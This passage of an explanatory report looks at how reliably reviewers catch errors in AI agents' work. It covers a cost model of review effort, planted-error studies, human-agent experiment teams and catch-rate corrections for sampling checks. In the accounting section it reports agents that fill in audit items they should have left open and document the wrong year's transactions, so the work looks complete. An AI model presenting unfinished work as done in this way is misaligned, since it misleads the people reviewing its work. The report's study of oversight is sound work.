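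These findings cover one model and one kind of brief. Lijo had also planned to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the agent that wrote the briefs made no mistakes in 140 attempts.

### Why a better agent may get less careful review

Lijo also uses a mathematical model to explain how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose a share *q* of an agent's drafts is wrong, and a reviewer who spends *V* minutes on a wrong draft misses the error with probability $e^{-V/\kappa}$, where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error. Repairing an error takes *R* minutes, and an error that gets through costs *c* minutes later. The expected cost of a draft is

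$$V + q\left[R\,(1-e^{-V/\kappa}) + c\,e^{-V/\kappa}\right].$$

Another minute of checking pays for itself until the expected saving falls to one minute:

$$\frac{q\,(c-R)}{\kappa}\,e^{-V/\kappa} = 1.$$

The reviewer should therefore stop when the chance of missing an error has fallen to

$$e^{-V/\kappa} = \frac{q^\dagger}{q}, \qquad \text{where } q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}.$$

The share of all drafts that are wrong and get through is *q* times this chance, which equals $q^\dagger$. With *κ* = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600 minutes, $q^\dagger$ is about 0.85%. If the agent is wrong 20% of the time, a sensible reviewer spends about 16 minutes on each draft and catches 96% of the errors. If the agent's error rate falls to 2%, the reviewer spends about 4 minutes and catches only 58%. In both cases, about 0.85% of the drafts go out with an error. If the agent's error rate is already below 0.85%,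 checking isn't worthwhile.

In this model, a better agent saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that reach customers until it is good enough not to need checking. A department also can't assume that a catch rate it measured with its old agent will hold for a more accurate one. The AI reviewer didn't follow the model closely, because it nearly always checked either everything or nothing, and Lijo didn't test the model on people. But the model explains how reviewers can catch a smaller share of errors over time even when everyone behaves reasonably.

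### Errors planted in scientific papers

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) summarises controlled trials in which researchers inserted errors or weaknesses into a manuscript and sent it to journal peer reviewers. The reviewers found between a quarter and a third of them, and training helped little. The trials show that experts can miss most of the errors in a document they are checking, though a refund reviewer may do better because checking a refund is a much narrower job than judging a scientific paper.

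AI reviewers can do better on similar tests. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all together caught 93. The combined result is encouraging because AI judges on a panel usually make many of the same mistakes. But Litvak did not count false alarms, which also add up when several reviewers are combined.

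All seven errors that no system caught were omissions that Litvak had created by deleting information from the paper. A reviewer who reads only what the agent wrote won't see what was left out, such as the second delivery date in the refund department.

The results also depend heavily on how obvious the planted errors are. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports tests with 357 errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, graded from subtle to blatant. Most systems caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. The strongest found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while some of the weakest found fewer than 5% of the blatant ones. A supplier could therefore raise the reported catch rate of most reviewers by planting easy errors.

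### What people catch that agents don't

Human review can be worthwhile even if people miss many errors, because they may find different ones. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) analysed the messages between one scientist and a team of AI agents during three experiments at a research facility. The agents controlled the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next.

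The scientist often caught errors that were visible in the plots or needed scientific judgment to spot. In one case, the scientist had set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 millimetres. The lead agent confirmed the setting, but the plot showed that the measured points were still 0.05 millimetres apart. The setting had no effect because of a bug in the program, which another agent then fixed. The agents also used files and calibration data to correct two of the scientist's mistakes, a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten.

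In 59% to 68% of the corrections, at least two participants were involved in making, finding or fixing the error. In two of the three experiments, the scientist caught about as many of the other participants' errors as the lead agent did. These figures come from a single scientist. They cover only errors that somebody corrected, not those that everyone missed, so they can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

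A refund department can still divide the work in the same way. Software can check every amount and date against the records, and people can look at the photograph of the kettle or a chart of refusals by product. A sudden rise in refusals for large orders might lead them to the two-parcel problem, which nobody would notice from a single file.

### Accounting, legal work and benefits

Most of these experiments involved web searches, programs or scientific papers. Research closer to business work describes some errors reviewers should expect, but gives less information about how many they catch.

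In accounting, *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) had auditors compare agents' audit documents with reference versions. The agents repeatedly filled in items they should have left open. When an agent was supposed to examine transactions after the end of the year but had not received the data, it sometimes documented transactions from the current year instead. This looks like a completed audit step unless the reviewer notices that the dates are wrong, so it is much harder to spot than a blank.

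A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described legal research tools that cite real cases but misstate what the court decided. A reviewer has to read the judgment to catch this kind of error, because checking that the case exists will not reveal it.

Courts have responded mainly by telling lawyers to check more carefully. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) analyses the AI rules that the New York courts introduced after more than 1,500 cases involving material invented by AI systems. Williams criticises the legal system for prescribing a review process instead of collecting evidence that the process works. The New York courts tell legal aid programmes to track their own error rates, although these organisations are among the least equipped to do so.

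Without a measured catch rate, planners have to assume one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of American food benefits and assumes that people correct 80% of the real errors an AI system flags. If they correct 60%, combining AI with ordinary review brings 24 jurisdictions to the target error rate, and if they correct all of them, it brings 27. With AI-flagged cases alone, the numbers are 17 and 21. An agency could measure its own catch rate before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

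### Planting errors among real decisions

A department can measure its catch rate by adding decisions it knows to be wrong to its reviewers' normal work. The steps are simple:

1. Copy closed claims and change the decisions so that they contain known errors.
2. Mix the copies with real decisions, without telling reviewers which ones they are.
3. Make sure the software cannot make or cancel a payment because of a copy.
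4. Divide the number of planted errors the reviewers catch by the number planted.

If reviewers catch 25 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 50%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 63%. If they catch 10 of 20, the interval is wider, from 30% to 70%. A few planted errors can therefore be enough to show that reviewers miss a lot, but too few to estimate the catch rate precisely.

The planted errors should resemble the real ones in type and number. Suppose the department plants 30 wrong amounts, of which reviewers catch 27, and ten wrongly refused two-parcel orders, of which they catch one. Overall they have caught 28 of 40, or 70%. But about half of the department's real errors are two-parcel orders, so the catch rate for its actual mix of errors is

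$$0.5 \times \frac{27}{30} + 0.5 \times \frac{1}{10} = 50\%.$$

Past decisions that customers successfully challenged are a good source of realistic errors. But they will under-represent errors that customers don't notice or complain about, such as refunds that are too high.

The number of planted errors can also affect the result. A sample of 300 normally contains about six wrong decisions, or 2%. Planting 50 more would raise the share to 16%, and reviewers who keep finding errors may become more alert than usual. Lijo's AI reviewer checked far more when told that errors were common. Planting five a month would raise the share only to 3.6%, but the department would need ten months to plant 50. The Microsoft participants saw wrong answers half the time, which is another reason to expect lower catch rates in ordinary work.

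Giving every reviewer the same planted errors makes it possible to compare reviewers or test a new review screen. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) planted 36 errors in a research paper written by an agent, then compared reviewers who had help from an AI auditor with reviewers who did not. A department could test its own screens this way before assuming that a clearer layout helps reviewers find more errors.

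### Correcting the result of a clean sample

A measured catch rate makes it possible to correct the sampling calculations. If a share *p* of the decisions is wrong and reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors they see, they will report any one randomly chosen decision as wrong with probability *pc*. This assumes that they never reject a right decision. The chance that *n* checks produce no reported error is then $(1-pc)^n$ instead of $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the new upper bound:

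$$p = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{c}.$$

For a clean sample of 300, the numerator is 0.99%. A catch rate of 50% doubles the bound to about 2%, so there could be 200 wrong decisions in the month instead of 100. Lower catch rates weaken the result further:

| Catch rate | Upper bound from 300 clean checks | Clean checks needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | About 300 |
| 75% | 1.3% | About 400 |
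| 50% | 2.0% | About 600 |
| 25% | 4.0% | About 1,200 |
| 8% | 12.4% | About 3,700 |

The last row uses the catch rate for the class-schedule defect, which one of 12 programmers fixed. If reviewers caught errors at that rate, finding none in a sample of 300 would be compatible with more than 1,200 wrong decisions a month.

The catch rate is uncertain, so a careful department would use the lower end of its confidence interval. If reviewers caught 25 of 50 planted errors, the lower end is 37%, and the bound becomes 2.7%. The department can be only about 92% confident in that bound, rather than 95%, because either of two estimates could now be wrong.

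If reviewers do find errors, the department can estimate the true error rate in a similar way, but it also has to allow for right decisions that they reject. If they report a share *r* of all decisions as wrong, and wrongly reject a share *f* of the right ones, the estimate is

$$p = \frac{r-f}{c-f}.$$

Suppose reviewers object to 12 of 300 decisions, or 4%. If they catch half of all errors and reject 1% of correct decisions, the estimated error rate is (0.04 − 0.01)/(0.50 − 0.01), or 6.1%. A second reviewer could instead examine the 12 objections and remove the false alarms, so that the estimate needs correcting only for missed errors.

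A low catch rate also undermines the rule of accepting a month's work only after 300 clean checks. A month with 1% wrong decisions passes 5% of the time if reviewers catch every error, but 22% of the time if they catch half. Fully checking every rejected month also no longer limits the wrong decisions left to about 12 on average. If the agent gets 5% of its decisions wrong, the department will reject nearly every month, but reviewers who catch half of the errors will leave 250 of the 500 in place after the full check.

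A second person checking the same files helps only if they catch errors the first missed. Two reviewers who each catch half of the errors independently would together catch 75%. If both overlook the same difficult cases, they could still catch only 50%. The department can also use planted errors to measure this overlap, by counting how many both reviewers miss.

Groups of claims with very different catch rates need separate corrections. If reviewers misread the two-parcel rule the same way the agent does, their catch rate for those orders is zero, and no number of clean checks can set an upper limit on the number of errors. Planting a few wrongly refused two-parcel orders would reveal the problem, provided that whoever prepares them has read the rule correctly.
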